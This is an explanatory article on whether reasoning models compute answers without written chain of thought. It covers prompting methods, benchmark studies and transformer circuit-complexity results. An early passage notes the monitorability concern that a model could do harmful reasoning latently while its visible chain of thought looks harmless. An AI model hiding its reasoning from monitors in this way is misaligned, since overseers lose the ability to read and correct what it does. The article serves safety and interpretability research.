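# Can language models answer correctly with an empty reasoning block, and do they compute before they answer?

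## What does it mean to answer with an empty reasoning block?

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3, is a large language model trained to write out its working before it replies. This working, usually called the chain of thought, appears in a marked part of the response called the reasoning block. The text after the block is the answer channel, which the user reads as the reply. Because the block can run to thousands of words, several developers let users switch it off.

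A model with an empty reasoning block still answers, often correctly. It may have worked through the steps internally, or the question may have been in its training data. The multiple-choice options may have revealed the answer, or the model may have put its working in the reply instead. Which of these happened matters for cost and for safety research that relies on reading chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that written reasoning can look harmless if a model is able to do the harmful part without writing it.

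### How a model gets from text to an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. The activations at one position, from the bottom layer to the top, form its residual stream, a running state that each layer adds to. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the system uses to choose the next token. One run through all the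 layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. To get another, the system appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the position of "tungsten" therefore can't reflect the addition that follows, but the position of "carbon" can draw on every word of the question.

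Because later text cannot change the activations at an earlier position, the system can compute them once and keep what later positions will need. At every layer, it stores a key and a value for each token in the key-value cache. Each new token compares its own query with all the stored keys and takes in a weighted mix of the corresponding values. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, calculate the size of this cache. A typical model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token (a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of eight attention heads). At two bytes per number, that comes to about 320 KiB per token. The token itself is only one choice from a vocabulary of about a hundred thousand, so even a dot that looks empty on the page gives later positions much more data to use than the dot itself contains.

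Later positions can make only limited use of those numbers, though. Layer 40 at one position can use what earlier positions had computed by the end of layer 39, but not what they computed at layer 60, because information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, never back down. The model can return a late result to layer 1 only by writing it as a token, which the next forward pass takes in. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through written text at some point.

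Suppose an 80-layer model writes "74" for tungsten's atomic number. The next pass starts with 74 as an input and can use all 80 layers for the addition. If the model instead computes 74 only in its activations, at layer 50 for example, 30 layers remain for the addition. Extra positions with no content do not relax this limit, because they allow more computation in parallel but not a longer chain of steps. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) distinguishes computation that can run in parallel from computation in which a later step depends on an earlier result.

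### How to empty the block

Some models let users turn reasoning on or off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning one model on a mixture of examples, some with reasoning in the block and some with an empty block, so that users can choose a mode with a flag in their message or a setting in the software. As *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, the software turns reasoning off by beginning the model's response with an opening marker and a closing marker with nothing in between, and the model has been trained to reply straight after that. Both modes use the same weights and layers, and differ only by a few tokens of text.

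Researchers can also empty the reasoning block of a model that has no switch for it by writing the start of its response themselves, which is called prefilling. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B a closed block containing only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and let the model continue from there. In the prompt templates in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), the user's message is the same with and without the dummy block, so the model is still asked to reason step by step after its reasoning block has been closed.

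Outsiders usually cannot prefill the responses of closed models, so they have to rely on instructions. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) started the responses of open-weight models with the opening of an answer box, but for the GPT series they had to ask for the boxed answer and nothing else. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared four degrees of suppression: the switch alone, an instruction that permits a short lead-in but no explanation, the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning", and a response that already begins "The answer is". The switch itself varies between models, and for Gemini-3-Flash, one of the six they tested, the lowest setting is "minimal" rather than off.

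### One question in five set-ups

The tungsten question comes from *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026). To work out the answer, a model has to recall that tungsten has atomic number 74 and carbon 6, then add them to get 80. The table shows what could appear between the question and the answer in each set-up. The wording of the reasoning is illustrative.

| Set-up | Text before the answer | Extra positions |
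|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | In the block: "Tungsten is element 74. Carbon is element 6. 74 + 6 = 80." | As many as the model writes: about 20 here, thousands on a hard problem |
| Empty block, free answer | Nothing in the block. In the answer channel, possibly: "Tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6, so the sum is" | The block's markers, plus whatever the model writes in its reply |
| Immediate answer | "Answer:" | A few fixed tokens |
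| Filler tokens | Ten dots, then "Answer:" | As many as the experimenter adds: 10 here, up to several hundred elsewhere |
| Reasoning cut short | "Tungsten is element 74.", then the end of the block and "Answer:" | As many as the experimenter keeps, from none to the full chain |

When the model reasons in full, all three numbers are already in the text before it answers, so the last step is little more than copying.

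"Non-thinking mode" normally means an empty reasoning block followed by a free-form answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a score of 91.2% for its largest model in this mode on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The output limit was 32,768 tokens, the same as in thinking mode. Because the model could work out the answer in its reply, the score doesn't measure what it can do without writing out its reasoning. Lei and colleagues found that models do derive answers in their replies on most open-ended questions.

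Only requiring an immediate answer rules out written steps. Brauer and colleagues told their models to give "just the number, nothing else" and showed them five solved examples in that form. Every token of the question has its own column of layers, so the model could recall tungsten's atomic number, 74, at "tungsten", before the text reaches "carbon". People often call this answering in a single forward pass, which is right about the number of layers in sequence but can wrongly suggest that all the computation happens at one token. A long answer loosens the restriction slightly, because each token after the first gets another pass.

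In the filler set-up, the model must still answer immediately, but dots, a count or the alphabet are added after the question. In most experiments the researchers supply these tokens, so the model cannot use them to write anything down. Dots placed before the question could hold no information about it, because a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Some researchers instead use problem repeats, which are extra copies of the question. Unlike dots, a repeat gives the model a second "tungsten" to process with the entire question already in context.

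Forced answering means cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer. It goes back at least to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which truncated chains of thought after each sentence. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the reasoning, closed the block and added a short phrase to elicit a number. At 0%, the model answers immediately. A model cut off after "Tungsten is element 74." still has to recall one fact and do a sum, but after "74 + 6 = 80" it only has to copy the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the correct answer already appeared in the part they kept. When the purpose is to save tokens, forced answering is called early exit. Qwen3 has a version called a "thinking budget". Once the reasoning reaches a set length, the system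 inserts a sentence about limited time, closes the block and has the model answer from the reasoning it has so far.

### Reading the activations

If a model answers "80" without writing anything first, the text doesn't show how it reached that answer. Researchers then examine the model's activations, mostly with three tools.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses a logistic regression that gives the probability that the information is there. A successful probe for "74" would show that the number is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

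The logit lens applies the unembedding step to the activation at a middle layer instead of the last one, which shows the tokens that score highest at that point. The method is an approximation. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model does rely on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. If researchers copy an activation from a run on "molybdenum plus carbon" (42 + 6) into a run on "tungsten plus carbon" (74 + 6) and the answer changes from 80 to 48, that activation carried the number the model then added.

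### What could explain a correct answer

One possible explanation is latent computation, in which the network recalled 74 and 6 and added them in its activations. If so, it should do about as well on other pairs of elements whose atomic numbers it can recall, including pairs whose sum has never appeared in print. The logit lens or a probe should find 74 and 6 in the intermediate activations, and patching in a different number should change the sum to match. Accuracy should also fall as the chain of dependent steps gets longer, because the network has a limited number of layers in which to carry them out.

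The model may instead have remembered the answer because training stored the whole question together with its answer. This happens when test questions get into the training data (contamination). Recalling that tungsten is element 74 also uses memory, but only as one step in a calculation. Lan and colleagues describe remembering the whole answer as a direct mapping from the meaning of a question to its answer. Such a mapping can survive a paraphrase, so they change the numbers instead of rewording the question, and keep the logic and the order of magnitude the same. A model that computes should score about the same on the old and new versions, while a model that remembers should do worse on the new one. In the tungsten question, one could replace carbon with nitrogen, which makes the answer 81. Filler tokens should make little difference to a remembered answer, because there is nothing to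 compute at the extra positions.

Shortcuts are harder to identify, since they can give right answers to questions the model has never seen. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) uses the term for direct associations between the subject of a question and its answer, and for surface rules that replace the intended steps. In one of its examples, models treat arithmetic operations as if the order of the numbers never mattered. This would not affect addition, but a model with this habit should answer 68 instead of −68 when asked for carbon's atomic number minus tungsten's. In general, a shortcut should work when its cue is present and produce characteristic errors when the cue is missing or misleading.

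The answer format can also help a model answer correctly. Random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right and a quarter of those with four options, and checking a given option may be easier than producing a number. Lei and colleagues put one geometry problem in three forms. The problem asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. One form proposes 50 as the answer to confirm or reject, another offers a choice between 2500, 2, 50 and 25, and the third is an open question. If the format accounts for a model's success, accuracy should drop when the same problem becomes open.

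Finally, the model may have written out its reasoning somewhere the experimenter did not count. The steps could be in the answer channel, in a short trace that a "minimal" setting still allows, or in a correction after a wrong first answer. In that case, they should appear in the complete output, if the provider shows it, and accuracy should fall when the experimenter blocks that text or scores only the first answer.

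More than one of these can be true of the same reply. For example, a model given the options 7, 12, 80 and 300 could choose correctly after recalling only that tungsten's atomic number is 74, because 80 is the only option slightly above it. That would be a single step of latent computation, with the answer options making the remaining steps unnecessary.

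## Do models stop writing out their reasoning when the block is empty?

Most current models still write out their reasoning when the block is empty and the reply is unrestricted, at least on problems that need calculation. They do it in the answer, more briefly than they would in the block. Only an immediate answer rules out written steps, and no setting guarantees an immediate answer, so researchers have to check the responses.

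### The NoThinking experiment

Ma and colleagues used the name NoThinking for their dummy block, which contains one sentence stating that the thinking is over. Their main test model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning an ordinary Qwen model on text from its larger reasoning model, R1. They compared NoThinking with the same model reasoning in full, and with a Qwen model of the same size that had no special training in reasoning. The seven benchmarks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and the mathematical part of OlympiadBench), programming (LiveCodeBench), and proofs that the Lean proof checker can verify (MiniF2F and ProofNet).

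The scores are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If the model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. A model that solves a problem in 4 of 64 attempts has a pass@1 of 6% on it but a pass@16 of 69%, so a large k gives high marks for finding the answer occasionally.

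On the two proof benchmarks, NoThinking did about as well as full reasoning at every k. On the other five, it was behind at k = 1 but caught up by the largest k (16 or 64). It used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens across all seven.

Ma and colleagues compared NoThinking with full reasoning at about the same length. They ran NoThinking first and recorded its average length. They then stopped the fully reasoning model slightly short of that length, closed its block if it was still open, and made it write a final answer. At about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3% and full reasoning 28.9%. This compares a short, finished solution with a long one cut off before it was finished. With around 3,500 tokens available, full reasoning was ahead again on a single attempt.

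The token counts already suggest that models did not answer immediately under NoThinking, because going from thousands of tokens to a bare number would cut token use by far more than four-fifths. The sample outputs confirm this. In one AIME problem, the model must find xy, given that x and y are both greater than 1 and log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10. The user tells the model to write the answer directly, without any thinking process. After the dummy block, the model writes "Let's solve the problem" and works through the solution in a 373-token reply. It uses the power rule to get log_x(y) = 10/x and log_y(x) = 5/(2y), notes that these are reciprocals, sets 10/x equal to 2y/5 and gets xy = 25.

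With full reasoning, the same problem took 6,099 tokens. The model reached xy = 25 fairly early, expressed doubt about it, then approximated an intermediate quantity to three decimal places and returned to 25. In a programming example, the task was to decide whether one swap can turn three shuffled letters into "abc". Full reasoning took 3,326 tokens and the short reply took 256. In the long reasoning, the model proposed counting the letters that were out of place, miscounted one case, and switched to trying every swap. The short reply listed its approach in numbered steps and then used the count correctly.

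The experiment supports the conclusion that much of the long search, backtracking and checking in a reasoning block is dispensable. Ma and colleagues took advantage of this by running many short attempts in parallel. On OlympiadBench, choosing among these attempts by the model's confidence gave 55.8%, against 54.1% for one full chain, with a ninth of the waiting time. They found the same pattern on AIME 2025, which was too new to be in existing models' training data, so the models probably weren't relying on memory. An obvious explanation is that they reasoned in their written solutions, so the experiment gives no evidence of reasoning without text. The proof benchmarks could not have given such evidence, because their answers consist of written steps.

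Later researchers have mostly understood NoThinking this way. *The Zero-Step Thinking* describes it as a baseline for drawing out a model's ability to produce a short chain of thought, and *When2Think* (2026) defines its own "NoThink" mode as skipping the reasoning block and entering the answer channel. Neither description implies that the model stops writing out its reasoning.

### Reasoning in the answer channel

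The distilled DeepSeek model was not trained to answer after an empty block, which might explain why it kept reasoning. Qwen3 was trained to do so, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* presents the empty block as a way for developers to stop the model from thinking. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by comparing Qwen3-8B in both modes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and average response length.

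| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 59.9%, 703 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens |
| GPQA (science questions) | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 30.2%, 775 tokens |

The replies after an empty block also contained words such as "wait" and "hmm". These words appeared 646 times across the MATH-500 responses, while the older model's responses contained none. To check whether the words accompanied real reasoning, Wang and colleagues used another language model to judge the outputs of three sizes of Qwen3. It classified 92% to 100% of the non-thinking outputs as containing reasoning in the visible reply, depending on the model and benchmark.

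They treat the older model as a case of answering without reasoning, which seems too generous. Stating the answer to a competition problem takes far fewer than 703 tokens, so that model was presumably writing out solutions too, but without reconsidering them. Counting "wait" measures hesitation and self-correction, and a response can contain a lot of calculation without either.

A training experiment by Wang and colleagues gives more evidence about where the accuracy comes from. They fine-tuned copies of one base model on 80,000 examples each. The copy trained only on examples without a reasoning block scored 53.1% on MATH-500, with replies averaging 430 tokens. Another copy, trained on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, scored 77.4% with its block empty, and its replies averaged 2,971 tokens, about seven times as long. Learning to reason in the block had changed what the model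 wrote outside it. Using more examples without reasoning, and adding a separate first phase of training on reasoning alone, shortened the replies again with little loss of accuracy, so developers can reduce this leakage of reasoning into the reply.

They can also increase it unintentionally. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports applying reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produces successful responses, to three models kept in non-thinking mode throughout. Both their outputs and their activations moved towards thinking mode. At a middle layer, the shift in that direction was 56% of the original difference between the two modes' activations for the 8-billion-parameter model, 40% for the 4-billion one and 21% for the 1.7-billion one. A developer who trains a model to score well with an empty block may therefore get one that reasons in its reply.

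### Thinking Inertia

Response length is a crude guide to all this. A stock opening such as "Let me think about this" adds tokens and no reasoning, while a single equation can hold the whole solution. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei and colleagues therefore separated the final answer from the visible text before it, and scored that text in three ways:

- The empty-thinking rate is the percentage of responses that contain a readable answer and nothing else of substance.
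- Relevance is the similarity between the question and the text before the answer. An embedding model turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if there is no text. A paraphrase of the question can score highly.
- The explicit inference rate is the percentage of responses in which a judge, GPT-5.5, finds at least one step of reasoning, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. A step counts even if it is wrong. Restating facts or asserting an answer does not count. The judge sees only the question and the text, so it can't be swayed by knowing which model or setting produced them.

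They applied these measures to Qwen3 in three sizes (4, 32 and 235 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. Two of the six prompting modes were references: thinking on, and thinking off with the added instruction "Think step by step". The other four were the degrees of suppression described earlier, including the switch alone and the strict instruction to answer "directly without any reasoning". The questions came from six benchmarks, two with yes/no answers (BoolQ and StrategyQA), two multiple-choice (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two open-ended (MATH and GSM8K, a set of school word problems).

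The explicit inference rates, over all six models, were as follows.

| Setting | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 5.15% | 45.57% | 99.69% |
| Thinking off, strict instruction | 0.12% | 5.39% | 62.00% |

Lei and colleagues use the term "thinking inertia" for models' tendency to keep writing out their reasoning when thinking is disabled, and to do so more as the range of possible answers widens. With the switch alone, most models gave a bare answer to 80% or more of the yes/no questions, but to almost none of the open-ended ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out reasoning on 99.9% of open-ended questions with thinking disabled. Relevance also rose as the range of answers widened, from 0.05 on yes/no questions to 0.41 and then 0.85 on open-ended ones.

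The main result rests on GPT-5.5's judgement, so the researchers checked it against people's. Five annotators read the text in a sample of 600 responses, 100 from each benchmark, without knowing the model, the setting or the judge's verdict. The annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 on whether a response contained explicit reasoning in 98.8% of cases on average. That figure includes 198 responses with no text, on which agreement was automatic, but agreement on the other 402 was still about 98%. The relevance scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the annotators' ratings. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the whole collection and put the open-ended rates at 98.55% and 61.02%, very close to the rates GPT-5.5 found.

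Whether a model writes out its reasoning depends on the subject as well as the format. On MMLU, where every question has four options, Qwen3-32B with thinking off gave a bare answer to 95.5% of humanities questions but only 36.4% of science and mathematics questions. It got 91.3% of the science and mathematics questions right, compared with 71.6% of the humanities ones, so it wasn't writing more because it was struggling. It gave a bare answer to 98.6% of professional law questions and to none in abstract algebra. An overall MMLU score for a non-thinking mode therefore mixes immediate answers on some subjects with worked solutions on others.

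### What happens when the prompt forbids reasoning

Across the five models whose thinking can be switched off completely, the strict instruction raised the average share of bare answers to open-ended questions from almost none to about 40%. Mean accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The models behaved very differently from one another.

| Model | GSM8K: bare answers | GSM8K: change in accuracy | MATH: bare answers | MATH: change in accuracy |
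|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 points | 2.0% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 points | 26.8% | −6.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 points | 1.2% | −1.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 points | 60.9% | −16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 points | 99.8% | −28.5 points |

The smallest and largest Qwen models kept writing out solutions, and their scores barely fell. The models that followed the prompt and answered immediately lost between 23 and 49 points on GSM8K. The average loss of 15 points understates the effect of answering immediately because it includes models that rarely did so. Anyone who ran only Qwen3-235B with this prompt and looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that it solves 96% of school word problems without reasoning.

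Prefilling the reply is a stricter test than the switch alone. Lei and colleagues started the response with "The answer is" and an open answer box, and graded only what the model put in that first box. For the four models that allow prefilling, mean accuracy on open-ended questions dropped from 83.8% with the switch alone to 32.8%. It fell from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple-choice questions and from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes/no questions. Formatting explains a little of this drop, since about a third of DeepSeek's first boxes were empty, unclosed or unreadable. But Qwen3-32B had just two such boxes in 5,687 responses and still scored only 33.6% on open-ended questions.

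Models can still write out reasoning after the answer box has been opened for them. In one response to a word problem, Qwen3-235B wrote "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" inside the box. Asked whether a giant crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, it answered yes, compared the sizes, and then corrected its answer to no. On open-ended questions, about one in six responses gave a second boxed answer that differed from the first. An experimenter who grades the last answer in such a response is grading the product of written reasoning. When Lei and colleagues moved the prefix to the end of the user's message, the models behaved much as they did with the switch alone.

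### The same questions in three forms

Yes/no and open-ended benchmarks differ in more than format. GSM8K, for example, requires more arithmetic than BoolQ. To isolate the effect of format, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and rewrote each one both as a yes/no question about a proposed answer and as an open question. The geometry problem about the rectangle is one of them. These are the results for Qwen3-32B with thinking off.

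| Form of the question | Accuracy | Bare answers | Explicit inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.9% |
| Multiple choice | 77.8% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Open-ended | 52.6% | 0% | 90.1% |

The problems are the same in all three forms, so the form must account for much of the difference in how often the model writes steps. The accuracy column is harder to interpret because guessing succeeds more often on the yes/no form. Under the strict instruction, accuracy fell to 69.6% on the yes/no form, 52.9% on multiple choice and 40.4% on the open form, so the written steps had been contributing to accuracy in all three.

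Lei and colleagues restrict their claims to visible text and make none about computation in the activations.

### A model that starts thinking again

Some models respond to a closed reasoning block by opening another. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the NoThinking block to QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained with reinforcement learning. They told the model to give its final answer immediately after a set phrase, then read all its responses to GSM8K and MATH-500 and sorted them by what it did.

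| What the model did | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 948 responses, 37.8% correct, 35 tokens | 118 responses, 52.5% correct, 29 tokens |
| Thought again, then closed the block a second time | 296 responses, 96.4% correct, 3,505 tokens | 379 responses, 97.6% correct, 9,296 tokens |
| Thought again without a closing marker | 75 responses, 92.0% correct, 4,037 tokens | 3 responses, all correct, 710 tokens |

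QwQ-32B scored 87.0% on MATH-500 with the dummy block in place, against 96.6% without it. The 87.0% is not strong evidence for reasoning without text, because only 62 of the 435 correct responses were immediate. Nearly all the others came after thousands of tokens of renewed thinking. The model answered 118 questions immediately, including those 62. With normal reasoning, it would have scored 99.2% on the same 118 questions, using an average of 5,714 tokens instead of 29. Skipping the written steps therefore cut token use by a factor of almost 200, compared with two to five for NoThinking.

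The 52.5% is probably too high an estimate for all of MATH-500, because the model in effect selected which questions to answer at once. With normal reasoning, it needed nearly twice as many tokens for the questions where it resumed thinking as for those it answered at once. Zhu and colleagues found signs of this selection before the model wrote anything. At the end of the dummy sentence, the model gave the marker that closes the block an average probability of 78% on questions it then answered at once, and 70% on those where it resumed thinking. Wrong immediate answers were often close, such as 16 instead of 15, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that some numerical processing had taken place.

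The distilled DeepSeek model accepted the closed block, but QwQ-32B often did not. *Thought Manipulation* (2025) reports the same split more generally. Distilled models stop thinking when they reach the closing marker, while models trained with reinforcement learning often continue until they meet some internal criterion. However, the distilled DeepSeek model still wrote out an orderly solution below the block, without the doubts and restarts of the block's usual exploratory style.

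### A checklist for empty-block results

Before treating a correct answer after an empty block as evidence of latent computation, a reader can check the following.

1. Did the experimenter ask for the answer and nothing else? A thinking switch or a dummy block does not do this.
2. Did the model comply? The average response length usually settles it. A bare answer to a maths problem takes a few dozen tokens at most, so an average in the hundreds means that most responses contain working.
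3. Does the score separate immediate answers from the others? If it doesn't, a minority of long responses can supply most of the correct answers. If it does, the immediate answers may be to the easier questions, and it is better to force an immediate answer to every question.
4. Which answer counts? It should be the first one, with no calculation in the answer box and no credit for later corrections.
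5. Could there be reasoning that the user does not see? With a closed model, a short visible reply is no proof that the provider's system generated nothing else.
6. What kind of answer does the question require? Proofs and programs contain steps by their nature, and answer options make guessing easier.

A result that passes on all six points shows that the model wrote no steps down, but it doesn't show whether the model computed the answer, remembered it or used a shortcut.

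## How much can a transformer compute before its first answer token?

A model that answers immediately can perform only as many successive steps as its layers allow, but it can do far more work in parallel, at different positions in the prompt. How much it can compute before the first answer token therefore depends on how well the problem splits into independent parts. Adding a long list of numbers splits very well, unlike following five cups through a long series of swaps.

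### A sum and a shuffle

A person adding 3 + 5 + 2 + 7 + 4 + 1 + 6 + 8 would probably keep a running total, which takes seven additions in a row. Adding in pairs takes three rounds, which give 8, 9, 5 and 14, then 17 and 19, then 36. Each round halves the list, so a thousand numbers take ten rounds. Attention can be faster still. If it gives every number the same weight, it computes their average in a single layer, however long the list is, and multiplying the average by the count gives the sum.

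Suppose five cups are in a row, A B C D E, and we swap the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 3. The row becomes B A C D E, then B C A D E, then B C E D A, and finally E C B D A. Here the order of the swaps matters. Reversing the first two would give C A B D E after two swaps instead of B C A D E, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough.

Some of this work can still happen in parallel. Two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, which one can work out without knowing where any cup is. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, again takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps. But nobody has found an equivalent of averaging that combines any number of rearrangements in a fixed number of rounds, and most complexity theorists believe that there isn't one.

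### Three classes of circuit

Theorists make this difference precise with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that each compute one bit from other bits. The number of gates measures the total work, and the depth, which is the longest path from an input to the output, measures how many steps must happen in sequence. A circuit class groups problems by how the circuits that solve them grow with the input length, n. In the three classes that matter here, the number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

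- **AC0** circuits have a fixed depth, however long the input is. Their gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. Such a circuit can check whether any of a million bits is 1, but circuits of this class can't determine in general whether most of the bits are 1, or whether the number of 1s is odd.
- **TC0** circuits also have a fixed depth, but they add majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1. This makes counting possible, so TC0 includes adding a long list of numbers.
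- **NC1** circuits use gates with at most two inputs, and their depth may grow with the logarithm of n, which means a constant number of extra steps each time the input doubles. NC1 includes the five-cup problem.

TC0 is strictly larger than AC0 and is contained in NC1, but nobody knows whether NC1 is strictly larger than TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

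The number of cups matters because the five-cup problem is NC1-complete. If TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC1. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) traces this result to work by Barrington in 1986. With four cups or fewer, the rearrangements form a solvable group, which has a simpler algebraic structure, and TC0 circuits can track them. Other problems face the same barrier as five cups, including evaluating long arithmetic expressions, according to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), and finding the end of a long chain of links, according to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026).

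### The theorems with and without written steps

To place transformers in these classes, theorists keep the number of layers fixed and let the input length n grow. They also choose a precision, which is the number of bits in each number the network handles. A common choice is logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows with log n, just enough to tell n positions apart.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) shows that a transformer with logarithmic precision can only solve problems in TC0 when it answers immediately. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the usual proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. Averaging over n positions requires majority gates, but the depth per layer stays constant, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass, whatever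 its weights. More precise arithmetic does not remove the limit, which *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends to precision far beyond practical use. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* attributes the limit to transformers' parallel design and predicts similar limits for any architecture parallel enough to train at massive scale.

Enough written steps remove the restriction. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that writing a number of tokens proportional to the input length n lets a transformer simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so tracking them takes an automaton with 120 states. The model writes down the arrangement after each swap, so the next forward pass only has to apply one more swap, which one or two layers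 can do. With a polynomial number of written tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The table summarises the main results, all for a fixed number of layers. The last column assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ.

| Before the answer | Precision | Problems the transformer can solve | Five cups, any number of swaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Constant | Only problems in AC0 | No |
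| Nothing | Logarithmic | Only problems in TC0 | No |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Constant | Exactly AC0 | No |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Logarithmic | Exactly TC0 | No |
| About log n written tokens | Logarithmic | Only problems in TC0 | No |
| About n written tokens | Logarithmic | At least every finite automaton | Yes |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Logarithmic | Exactly P | Yes |

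For their positive results on written tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised transformer in which attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and gives none to the rest, a position does not attend to itself, and the network can normalise a selected part of a vector instead of the whole. Their upper limits hold without these assumptions.

### What filler tokens can and cannot add

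Filler tokens give the network more positions but no more layers. The extra positions can help with problems that have many independent parts. Suppose the question is whether any three of 100 given numbers add up to zero. There are 161,700 possible trios. With one filler token for each trio, each filler position can retrieve its three numbers and check whether they add up to zero, and the final position can check whether any trio did. Because the tests run in parallel, this takes only a few layers. Pfau and colleagues trained small models to use dots as filler tokens on a problem of this kind.

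Merrill and Sabharwal generalised this idea in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025). They express a problem as a logical formula about positions in the input and assign one filler token to each setting of the formula's variables. For an input of length n, a formula with k variables takes n^k tokens. Every problem in TC0 has such a formula, so fixed-depth transformers with enough filler can solve all of them. They cannot solve any problem outside TC0.

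In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) used a more literal construction, in which filler tokens represent the gates and wires of a circuit. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The first copies earlier results to the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. They proved that filler lets constant-precision transformers solve problems they otherwise could not. Without filler, the input length limits the size of the circuit a transformer can simulate, and some AC0 problems need larger circuits. They could not prove the same for logarithmic precision, because mathematicians know too little about which problems require large TC0 circuits.

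These results used different idealised models, which left some doubt about how much they depended on the details of each model. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that precision and depth affect what a transformer can compute, but the type of attention and the size of the vectors do not, once there is enough filler and each position can hold enough bits to distinguish it from the others.

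In the adding example, filler helps when the network has to do more than take an average. Suppose the numbers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the question is whether their sum is odd. Five filler positions can each test a different threshold. The first tests whether there is at least one 1, the second whether there are at least two, and so on up to five. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the results are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The next layer alternately adds and subtracts them, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0, and gets 1, which means the sum is odd.

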